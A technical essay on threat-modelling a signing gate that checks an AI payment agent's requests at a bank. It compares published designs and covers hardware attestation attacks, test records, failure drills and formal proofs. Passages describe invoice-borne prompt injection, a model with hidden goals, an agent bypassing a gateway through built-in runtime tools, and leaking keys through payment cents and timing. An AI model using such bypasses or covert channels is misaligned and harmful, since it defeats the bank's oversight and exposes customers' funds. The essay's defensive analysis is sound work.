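A simple program could have helped more than a fourth signer. The exchange meant to make a routine transfer between its own wallets, so a program that read the actual transaction and allowed only plain transfers to those wallets would have rejected it. At the bank, reviewers should likewise be able to stop a payment that passes the fixed rules, but not to approve one that fails them.

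### What a configuration hash proves

The issuer may want to know which software is making a request. The configuration hashes in a record show only what someone declared, so an attacker on the compute plane can declare the approved model while running another.

Campbell's optional link to supply-chain records doesn't solve this. With that link, the configuration hashes are taken from signed documents about how the developer built the model, "rather than computed at runtime". If an attacker replaced the model, the issuer's later records would still contain the old hashes. Campbell writes that attestation will reveal altered agent software when the issuer next creates a record, but this is true only if something outside the attacker's control measures the software.

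Protected hardware can take that measurement. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The hardware hashes the program and signs a report of the hash. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a key service can require such a report before it releases a key. The bank's issuer could require one before it signs a record.

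A valid report would show the issuer that approved software is running, but that software can still make a harmful request. For example, an unaltered agent that has followed an instruction hidden in an invoice will produce a valid report. The report also depends on a secure build environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker there can insert malicious code before anyone computes the approved hash. They suggest detecting this by having separate parties build the program from the same source code and compare the results.

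The issuer also has to know which machine it is talking to. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes how researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection. None stopped an attack in which a client checks a legitimate server but ends up encrypting its data to a malicious one.

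Since 2025, researchers have also broken the hardware protections themselves, in several cases well enough to forge reports.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail and Battering RAM, 2025 | Physical access to a server | Exposes protected memory, which lets the attacker forge reports on some Intel systems |
| BadFuse, May 2026 | Control of the host's software and firmware | Forges reports on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips |
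| DDRop, September 2026 | Physical access to a server | Interferes with protected machines on Intel and AMD, and forges reports on Intel TDX |
| Mior, September 2026 | Control of the host's software | Reads or changes protected memory on AMD systems, or forges reports |

The physical attacks matter most to a bank that uses TEEs to guard against the people around its servers. The attack in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) uses a small, cheap device that takes minutes to install, so a technician could add it during ordinary maintenance. Chip makers don't promise to stop such a person. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix because physical attacks are outside its threat model, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on attacks of this type. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai,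 2026) argues that a real fix requires new memory-encryption hardware and that waiting for it is unrealistic for now.

An attacker could pose as the bank's system without entering the building, by buying a server of the same type, compromising it at home and using it to forge reports. Sakurai proposes that each organisation sign a list of the processors it manages, so that the issuer can reject reports from any other processor, even forged ones. Each check would take about five milliseconds. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, so the bank still needs locked cages and two-person maintenance.

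Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a series on hardware controls for AI, distinguish enclosures that show signs of tampering from those that respond to it by permanently disabling the chip. The first kind is enough if the bank only wants to learn later that someone opened a server, but it would need the second kind to stop forged reports before they lead to payments.

The software attacks are a greater threat to Campbell's design, because his attacker may already control the host. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret from which an affected AMD chip derives its signing keys. With that secret, an attacker can forge reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD has patched. *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack on the same AMD technology. A list of the bank's processors wouldn't help here, because the forged report would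 come from a processor on the list.

The bank can still use attestation to catch outdated software and less capable attackers, and it should refuse reports from chips with known breaks. But a good report shouldn't be its reason for letting the issuer sign a payment. The gate's formal guarantee doesn't depend on these reports, so it holds for all four rows of the table.

### Harm without an attacker

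Campbell excludes harm that involves no adversarial intent, such as when a model makes things up. He argues that other researchers study these failures with different methods, and that a design for both adversarial and unintended harm would address neither well.

There is a good case for this exclusion. A bank can measure how often its agent misreads an invoice and plan for that rate, but an attacker looks for the input that causes the most damage. A low average error rate in testing is therefore weak evidence of security against an attacker, and a defence against attackers may not make the agent more accurate.

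The argument for including honest mistakes in the threat model is that the issuer can't observe intent. An agent that processes 5,000 invoices an hour and misreads one in a thousand drafts five wrong payments an hour, and the issuer can't tell these from fraudulent ones. Comparing the payment with the order catches both. If the bank leaves honest mistakes out of the threat model, its testers may never test for them, although they will probably be more common than attacks.

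A model that deliberately works against its operator is harder to classify. Thiergart and colleagues count it as an insider threat but leave specific measures to later versions, because defences against foreign intelligence services overlap substantially with those needed against such a model. This is reasonable for network isolation and limits on outgoing data, which work against a hostile program whatever its origin.

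Defences against human insiders, such as vetting and the threat of prison, work less well against an AI agent. Two-person approval works because two employees rarely share the same bad motive, but if the bank uses the same model to draft and check payments, a hidden goal could affect both steps. The agent also handles all 5,000 requests an hour, far more than any clerk could.

The bank can reasonably leave the causes of bad model behaviour out of its threat model, but it should include the effects. It could state that the issuer's rules apply to every request, whether the request results from an attack, an error or the model's own aims. It should then test those rules with an agent that its engineers have told to steal.

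### Messages hidden in permitted payments

A payment can also be correct in every respect and still carry stolen information. Suppose an attacker on the compute plane wants to send out a secret key and controls a company that the bank pays. If the payment format allows a 140-character reference, as Europe's SEPA format does, the attacker can write a 256-bit key there as 64 hexadecimal characters. The issuer signs the reference with the rest of the payment, and the gate confirms that nobody has altered it.

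Removing the free text leaves smaller channels. If the attacker can choose the cents in each amount, every payment carries about 6.6 bits. The attacker can also convey one bit per payment by sending it slightly early or late. At 5,000 payments an hour, someone who can observe them all receives a 256-bit key this way in about three minutes.

Campbell accepts that no architecture can eliminate such leaks. He limits them with slower connections, content inspection and a fresh environment for each run of the model, so that a run ends before much information gets out. These measures protect large files well. Even if a thief could read the cents of every payment, a one-terabyte model would take about 27,000 years to leak. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same arithmetic in physically capping the data that leaves the machines holding a model's weights. Such limits do little to protect a key or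 a password, which an attacker can send in one short run or divide among several.

The bank can close most of these channels by giving the agent less to write. The agent names an invoice, and the issuer builds the payment itself, taking the amount and account number from the bank's records and generating a standard reference. If the bank also releases payments at fixed times in order of invoice number, their timing and order carry very little information. The agent can still send a few bits through its choice of which invoices to pay. These restrictions work because a payment has only a few fields and the bank already knows what they should contain. An agent that writes letters to customers has to choose its own words, and the bank can't remove a message hidden in them the same way.

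## Writing the threat table and testing the gate

A reviewer can judge the bank's decisions about replay, keys, algorithms and the issuer's rules only if one document contains them all. The document should start with the gate's guarantee, the threat level, the trusted base and a date. A table should follow, with one row per attack, written so that a reviewer can dispute any row without reading the gate's code.

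### The bank's threat table

The bank promises that every payment the gate releases has its own earlier authorization from the issuer, and that the gate releases it only once. The bank claims this at OC3, against an attacker who controls the compute plane and has the help of any one employee. The table applies only if the bank has repaired the gaps in Campbell's twelve steps and the gate looks up each record in the issuer's own list before releasing a payment.

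| Attack | Capability needed | Promise | Check or assumption | Worst remaining damage | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forge a payment | Access to the gate | Inside | Signature checks | None | Sign with an unknown key |
| Alter a signed payment | Compute plane | Inside | Hash check | Delay | Change one byte |
| Reuse a record | Copy of a record | Inside | Shared list of used numbers | None | Send one record to every gate copy at once |
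| Turn back the clock | Control of the time source | Inside | Stored expiry time | Delay | Clock drill |
| Restore an old gate | One backup administrator | Inside | Hardware counter | Delay | Snapshot drill |
| Downgrade the algorithm | Compute plane | Inside | Algorithm tied to each key | None | Sign with unlisted algorithms |
| Exploit a signature library | One unknown flaw | Inside | Second library | None | Make one library accept everything |
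| Sign with the agent's key | Compute plane | Inside | Chains of exactly two records | None | Submit a chain of three |
| Exploit a parsing difference | Compute plane | Inside | Strict payment format | None | Repeat the "amount" field |
| Steal the issuer's key | One vault administrator | Inside | Lookup in the issuer's list | None | Sign with a copied test key |
| Change a gate | One gate administrator | Inside | Two-person changes | Delay | Attempt a change alone |
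| Certify a false issuer | Two of five root-key holders | Inside | Three signatures | None | Submit two signatures |
| Steal the issuer's key and edit its list | Two administrators | Outside | Assumption: the two teams don't collude | Payments under $10,000 until detection, plus ten minutes | Issuer drill |
| Take over the root | Three root-key holders | Outside | Assumption: no attacker controls three | Any payment until staff update every gate | Replace a test root |
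| Hold back a payment | Compute plane | Outside | Expiry and cancellations | Payment up to 48 hours late | Submit a cancelled payment |
| Request a payment twice | Compute plane | Outside | One record per invoice | Duplicates of invoices entered twice | Request two records for one invoice |
| Get a harmful payment approved | A false invoice | Outside | Issuer's rules and limits | $19,800 a day per payee | Tell a test agent to steal |
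| Hide data in payments | Compute plane | Outside | Issuer fills in the fields | A few bits per payment | Try to send out a test key |
| Go around the gate | A stolen staff password | Outside | Assumption: no other route is open | Any payment the engine accepts | Try every known input |
| Alter a released payment | Control of the payment engine | Outside | Assumption: the engine is sound | Any payment | Compare the engine's payments with the gate's log |
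| Block all payments | Compute plane | Outside | Manual procedure | No automatic payments | Shut the gate for an hour |

"None" means no unauthorized payment, provided that the check works. "Outside" means that something other than the gate has to prevent the loss. The bank should still read the rows marked "Outside", because they contain all of the largest possible losses.

Each assumption also needs an owner, a named person who has to notice when it stops being true.

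| Assumption | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The payment engine accepts instructions only from the gate and from routes the compute plane can't reach | Head of payments | Monthly attempts from the compute plane |
| The payment engine is sound | Payment engine's lead engineer | Daily comparison with the gate's log |
| The key vault and the issuer's list have no administrator in common | Access manager | Current list of accounts |
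| No attacker controls three root-key holders | Chief security officer | Custody log and vetting records |
| Nobody can forge the two signature schemes | Lead cryptographer | Dated review of new results |

### Where published designs draw the line

Five other designs from 2025 and 2026 put a check between an AI system and its effects. Of these, *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) has the most carefully divided threat model, with separate lists for the attacker's abilities, the threats covered, the assumptions and the exclusions. aiAuthZ is a gateway on a separate machine that decides whether an agent may use a tool. Each user message carries a timestamp, a single-use number and a code computed with the user's secret key. The gateway checks each tool call against the permissions of the user who sent the last verified message.

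The attacker can put any text anywhere the model reads. Kodathala promises only that a deceived model can't exceed the user's authority, not that the model will resist deception. That guarantee would help if an outsider posed as a manager in a chat channel. It would help the bank less, because its agent reads a poisoned invoice while working under the bank's own authority, so only the limits on payees and amounts would restrict the agent.

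Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios, running each scenario five times and counting the scenario as a failure if the model made the dangerous call even once. Models with complete results refused in 38% to 100% of scenarios. No dangerous call got past the gateway, although Kodathala acknowledges that this follows directly from a policy that denies those calls.

A second test used the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on AI agents. The attacks failed against both models even without the gateway, so it had little room to improve the results. The gateway's list of known payees helped it block seven calls that served the attacker. But the gateway also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. A bank that pays new suppliers every day would need a quick way to add them to the list.

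The most useful result for the bank came from trials with two agent runtimes, the programs that run an agent and its tools. When Kodathala left a runtime's built-in tools switched on, the model used them for the sensitive action and bypassed the gateway. Kodathala now supplies a program that checks for this configuration. Kodathala recommends running the check routinely, not only at installation.

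*From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an employee writes out a workflow in advance as a series of permitted steps. Each step contains the hash of the next, so one signature at the start covers the whole series. The AI proposes tool calls, and a verifier allows a call only if it fits the current step. According to the paper's theorem, an attacker has a negligible chance of getting any other call allowed, provided that nobody can forge the signature or find two inputs with the same hash. Weng and colleagues also assume that employees keep their signing keys secure.

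The theorem is only as strict as the steps the employee signs. If a step permits any payment under $10,000 to a registered supplier, it permits a $9,900 payment to the attacker's shell company if that company is registered as a supplier. The proof covers forged signatures, altered or missing steps, and unsigned text, but not someone resubmitting a complete old series of signed steps. The signed part contains a hash and the number of steps, but no separate expiry time or single-use number. A bank would have to put these in the steps or add its own replay check.

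The measured results are strong for calls that the steps don't permit. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in up to 69.4% of runs without protection. With protection, the success rate was zero for three of four models and 8.3% for GPT-4o-mini, where the only successful attacks came from a task that counted mentioning a hotel as success. Weng and colleagues also built 85 cases in which the attacker keeps the right financial tool but changes details such as the payee or amount. GPT-4o-mini made the attacker's call in all 85 without protection and in none with it. In 30 simulated office tasks without attacks, the protected agent fully completed four and the unprotected agent five, a modest loss.

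*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) describes the Accountability Proof Block, which records who allowed a halted agent to resume. The system supplies the evidence, and a registered person signs it together with a decision. The threat model covers outsiders, a compromised system process, replay and tampering in transit, but excludes an attacker who has stolen a person's signing key. Fernandez calls the block an accountability mechanism, not an access control, because a key holder can still sign a malicious decision. A version that requires several signatures gives some protection against key theft. None of 2,000 attempts with one stolen key met a two-signature requirement.

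*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the most extreme attacker, an AI with "infinite intelligence", complete knowledge of the system's design and the worst possible intentions. In its design, a separate module checks the AI's commands against signed rules before a machine carries them out. Wang and colleagues claim a rigorous formal proof of security and report a prototype.

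Their assumptions remove much of the threat. They assume that the AI runs on a separate device from the system it controls, that it can't attack hardware, and that humans can write rules that prevent foreseeable disasters. At the bank, the last assumption would mean that the issuer already knows how to recognise every serious fraud, which is the hardest part of the problem.

Wang and colleagues also argue that even this AI could break the cryptography only by trying every key. They estimate that this would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years for a 256-bit key, even if each of 8 billion people contributed a 128-core processor. The arithmetic is right, but an infinitely intelligent attacker would look for a shortcut first. The quantum attack on module lattices that Claude found in November shows that shortcuts can exist where cryptographers don't expect them. The paper makes its guarantee conditional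 on standard cryptographic assumptions, so the phrase "provable safety under extreme threat models" in its title is stronger than its actual claim.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) argues that an AI agent must not take consequential actions outside boundaries that someone has authorized in advance. A gate allows, holds or denies each action under a signed policy. Ahn offers no unconditional guarantee if an attacker takes over the gate or the root key behind the policy's signature, and calls the design's five safety properties "design obligations, not proven theorems". The paper reports no implementation or measurements.

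Ahn's most useful contribution is a short checklist of what an attacker might compromise: the gate, the policy-signing key, a privileged operator, the operating system's kernel and the external service. A threat model must state whether the attacker can compromise each one. Campbell's exclusions don't settle this for the gate, its administrators or its kernel.

| Design | What the attacker may control | What must stay out of reach | Harm left outside | Evidence |
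|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell | The compute plane | Root key and its HSM | Model errors without an attacker | Specification |
| Kodathala | The agent and everything it reads | Gateway and users' keys | Harm within the user's authority | Tests on 15 models |
| Weng and colleagues | The AI planner, documents and tool results | Signing keys and cryptographic server | Harm within the signed steps | Theorems and benchmark tests |
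| Fernandez | A system process and messages in transit | People's signing keys | Malicious decisions by key holders | Theorems and simulated attacks |
| Wang and colleagues | An AI that knows the whole design | Hardware | Harm that the rules permit | Claimed proof and prototype |
| Ahn | Prompts, documents and the model | Gate and signing root | Harm that no rule covers | None |

A bank comparing these designs should start with the column listing what an attacker must not be able to reach. An ordinary thief who reaches something in that column can defeat a design meant to stop a superintelligence, so the attacker's intelligence is a poor measure of how strong a design's guarantee is.

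### Records the gate must reject

The easiest way to test a gate is to send it bad records. Campbell suggests using a leading AI model to generate malformed, replayed and out-of-scope chains of records. The model would run in a separate installation whose gates never release anything to a working system.

The bad records used to test the gate need valid signatures. If a tester changes the target in a genuine record, the signature no longer matches, and the gate rejects the record at step 4, before it compares the targets at step 6. The bank should therefore set up a test issuer that signs records with exactly one mistake each, such as a wrong target or an expired date. A test passes only if the gate rejects the record at the expected step.

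Fernandez ran nine attacks against 200 records each, and the verifier caught all 1,800 attempts. Eight of the attacks made the signature invalid, so 1,600 of the tests exercised the same check. The other attack replayed each record six minutes after its creation, past the five-minute limit. These tests therefore didn't try a second use within the limit, which the verifier has a separate check for.

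Repeating a test adds little when the check gives the same answer every time. Even if all 1,800 attempts had been independent and random, a perfect score would show with 95% confidence only that the verifier misses fewer than about 0.17% of such attempts. That bound wouldn't apply to attackers, who don't choose their attempts at random and need only one miss to succeed.

The most valuable test records are those that a gate built exactly from Campbell's steps would accept:

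- a payment record signed with the agent's own key;
- a record with a wider scope than the issuer's certificate;
- a record from an issuer whose certificate the bank has withdrawn;
- a record with a purpose that isn't on the registered list;
- a record in a format version that the bank no longer supports.

The bank should also include genuine records, because a gate that rejects everything would pass all the tests above. A tester can also evaluate the tests themselves by switching off one of the gate's checks at a time, much as El-Hadedy tested WADJET's proof. If every test still passes with step 7 switched off, the bank has no test that covers that step.

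The bank can't conclude that the gate would reject a bad record nobody has thought of, no matter how many others it rejects. The tests also don't show whether the issuer should have signed the good records.

### Failure drills

In a drill, the bank breaks something on purpose and watches how the gate and the staff respond. It can run the drill on a copy of the gate, using one-cent payments between its own accounts.

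| Drill | What the tester does | The bank passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Lost audit log | Fills the log's disk during a payment run | Nothing goes out without a log entry, and staff reissue the blocked payments without paying anyone twice |
| Wrong clock | Moves the clock three days back, then three days forward, resubmitting used records each time and again after correcting it | The gate rejects every used record |
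| Restored snapshot | Releases payments, then restores that morning's backup | The gate refuses to run until its list is up to date |
| Withdrawn issuer | Withdraws a test issuer's certificate and cuts one gate off from the status list | Every gate refuses that issuer's records within ten minutes |

The tester should also send one record to several copies of the gate at the same time. If each copy keeps its own list of used numbers, replays can get through without causing a crash or error message, and Kodathala warns that operators may believe they are rejecting replays when they aren't.

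Staff should time each recovery and record the times in the damage column. Suppose the table lists ten minutes for withdrawing an issuer, but the drill takes four hours because only one person knows the procedure. At 5,000 payments an hour, the thief gets 20,000 payments through instead of about 830.

A drill shows how the bank handles a failure that someone expected. It doesn't rule out an attacker causing the same failure unnoticed, and a test copy may have different settings from the live gate. Real incidents also combine failures. For example, a restored server may start with the wrong time, so at least one drill should test the snapshot and clock failures together. If managers announce every drill in advance, the recovery times will be shorter than they would be for an unexpected failure at night.

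### What a formal proof adds

Tests check the gate on particular records, while tools such as Tamarin Prover and ProVerif examine every possible sequence of messages in a simplified model. An engineer describes what the issuer, the gate and the attacker can each do, then writes the promise as a formula. The tool proves the formula, finds an attack, or fails to reach an answer.

The exclusions in the threat model become exceptions in the formula. For Campbell's original design, the part of the promise about earlier authorization becomes:

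> Release(e, o, t, x) at time j ⇒ Authorize(e, o, t, x) at some time i < j, or the attacker learned the issuer's key before j, or the attacker learned the root key before j.

This lets the bank check its table. If the tool finds an attack that none of the exceptions covers, either the design has a flaw or the table is missing an exclusion. If the tool can still prove the formula after the engineer deletes an exception, the bank can move that row inside the promise. For example, once the model includes the lookup in the issuer's list, the engineer could try deleting the exception for the issuer's key.

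The engineer should also test the model itself. If the engineer copies Campbell's steps exactly and gives the agent a signing key, the tool should find the forged payment signed with that key. If it doesn't, the model leaves out something important. The engineer should also confirm that the model can release at least one honest payment, since a gate that never releases anything satisfies the formula.

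Tamarin is good at modeling memory that changes, such as the gate's list of used numbers, but an engineer may have to guide it through a difficult proof. ProVerif often needs less guidance, but it approximates how memory changes, so it can report replays that a real gate would stop.

Neither tool checks the program the bank runs, so a proof can't replace tests of the gate's code. A proof covers clocks and crashes only if the engineer includes them in the model.

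### Campbell's limitations and criteria

Campbell acknowledges that deployments and infrastructure are missing, and that protection against the worst failures, including theft of the root key and intrusion into the authority plane, depends on the integrity of the operator's organisation "rather than on cryptographic hardness". The bank's custody log and list of administrators are therefore as much a part of its security case as the signature scheme.

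Two of the limitations he describes concern the wider architecture. Operators set their own monitoring thresholds, so two organisations facing the same threat may respond differently. Some parts of the architecture also suit some settings better than others. For instance, vetting the people who may use a powerful model fits an AI company more naturally than industrial control systems.

Campbell then lists four claims that later measurements could prove wrong.

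| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Checking a two-record chain adds about one to two milliseconds | Working gates take materially longer |
| The monitoring system stops the right operations | It routinely halts harmless operations, or fails to react to harmful ones |
| Restricting access to powerful models protects for only months | Restricted access still protects after more than two years |
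| Supply-chain records make it possible to trace every output from a compromised component | An operator has both kinds of record but can't trace the outputs |

Publishing such criteria is good practice, and few comparable designs do it. But "materially" and "routinely" are not defined numerically. A check that took ten milliseconds would disprove Campbell's estimate, yet it would add only 50 seconds to the bank's processing each hour. None of the four criteria tests whether the gate resists an attack, so a gate could meet all of them while releasing forged payments.

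The bank should add its own test, under which the promise is false if an attacker with only the powers the threat model allows gets one unauthorized payment released. Campbell's steps as written fail this test if the agent holds its own signing key.

### Signs of a bad threat model

A reviewer can find many problems by comparing parts of the document, such as an exclusion that contradicts the stated threat level. Suppose the bank claimed OC3 but marked every theft of the issuer's key as outside the promise. OC3 includes a dishonest vault administrator, so the bank would have to lower its claim or add a check. The table above adds the lookup in the issuer's list, so one administrator is no longer enough for an attack, and it excludes only the case in which two administrators work together.

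Another sign is a limit that no check enforces, such as the scope limit that Campbell claims for a stolen issuer key. For every number in the damage column, the reviewer should ask which line of code enforces it and which test fails if someone deletes that line. The $19,800 limit comes from the issuer's running total, and the ten-minute limit comes from the maximum age of the status list.

An assumption without an owner is harder to spot, because it may be true when someone writes it down. "The gate's clock is correct" is a typical example. The network team runs the time service and the payments team runs the gate, so each may believe the other is watching the clock. The reviewer should ask the named owner when they last checked the assumption and what they would do if it failed. An assumption counts as unowned if its listed owner is a department or has left the bank.

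### When to reopen the document

Campbell rejects quarterly or annual attack exercises as too slow and ties them to events instead. A new test result, a powerful open-weight model, an incident at another organisation or a change in the cryptography would each start a different exercise. The bank can use similar events to reopen particular rows of its threat table:

- **An AI system passes a harder hacking test.** Review every row that relies on keeping an attacker out of the authority plane.
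- **An open-weight model reaches the level of a model that was previously restricted.** Review how many attackers now have the abilities in the capability column.
- **Cryptographers publish a better attack on a signature scheme or hash function.** Review the signature rows and the plan for replacing the algorithm.
- **Someone adds an input to the payment system or changes the payment format.** Review the rows on other routes and parsing differences.
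- **The bank changes the validity period, a payment limit or the number of gates.** Recalculate the damage column.
- **An assumption's owner leaves, or two teams merge.** Review every row that relies on separate people.
- **A drill fails, or another organisation suffers an attack that no row describes.** Correct or add the row before the next release of the gate's software.

The document also needs an expiry date in case nobody notices an event. Six months is a reasonable maximum because, at the pace AISI estimated in February, leading models will by then be able to complete hacking tasks about 2.4 times as long.
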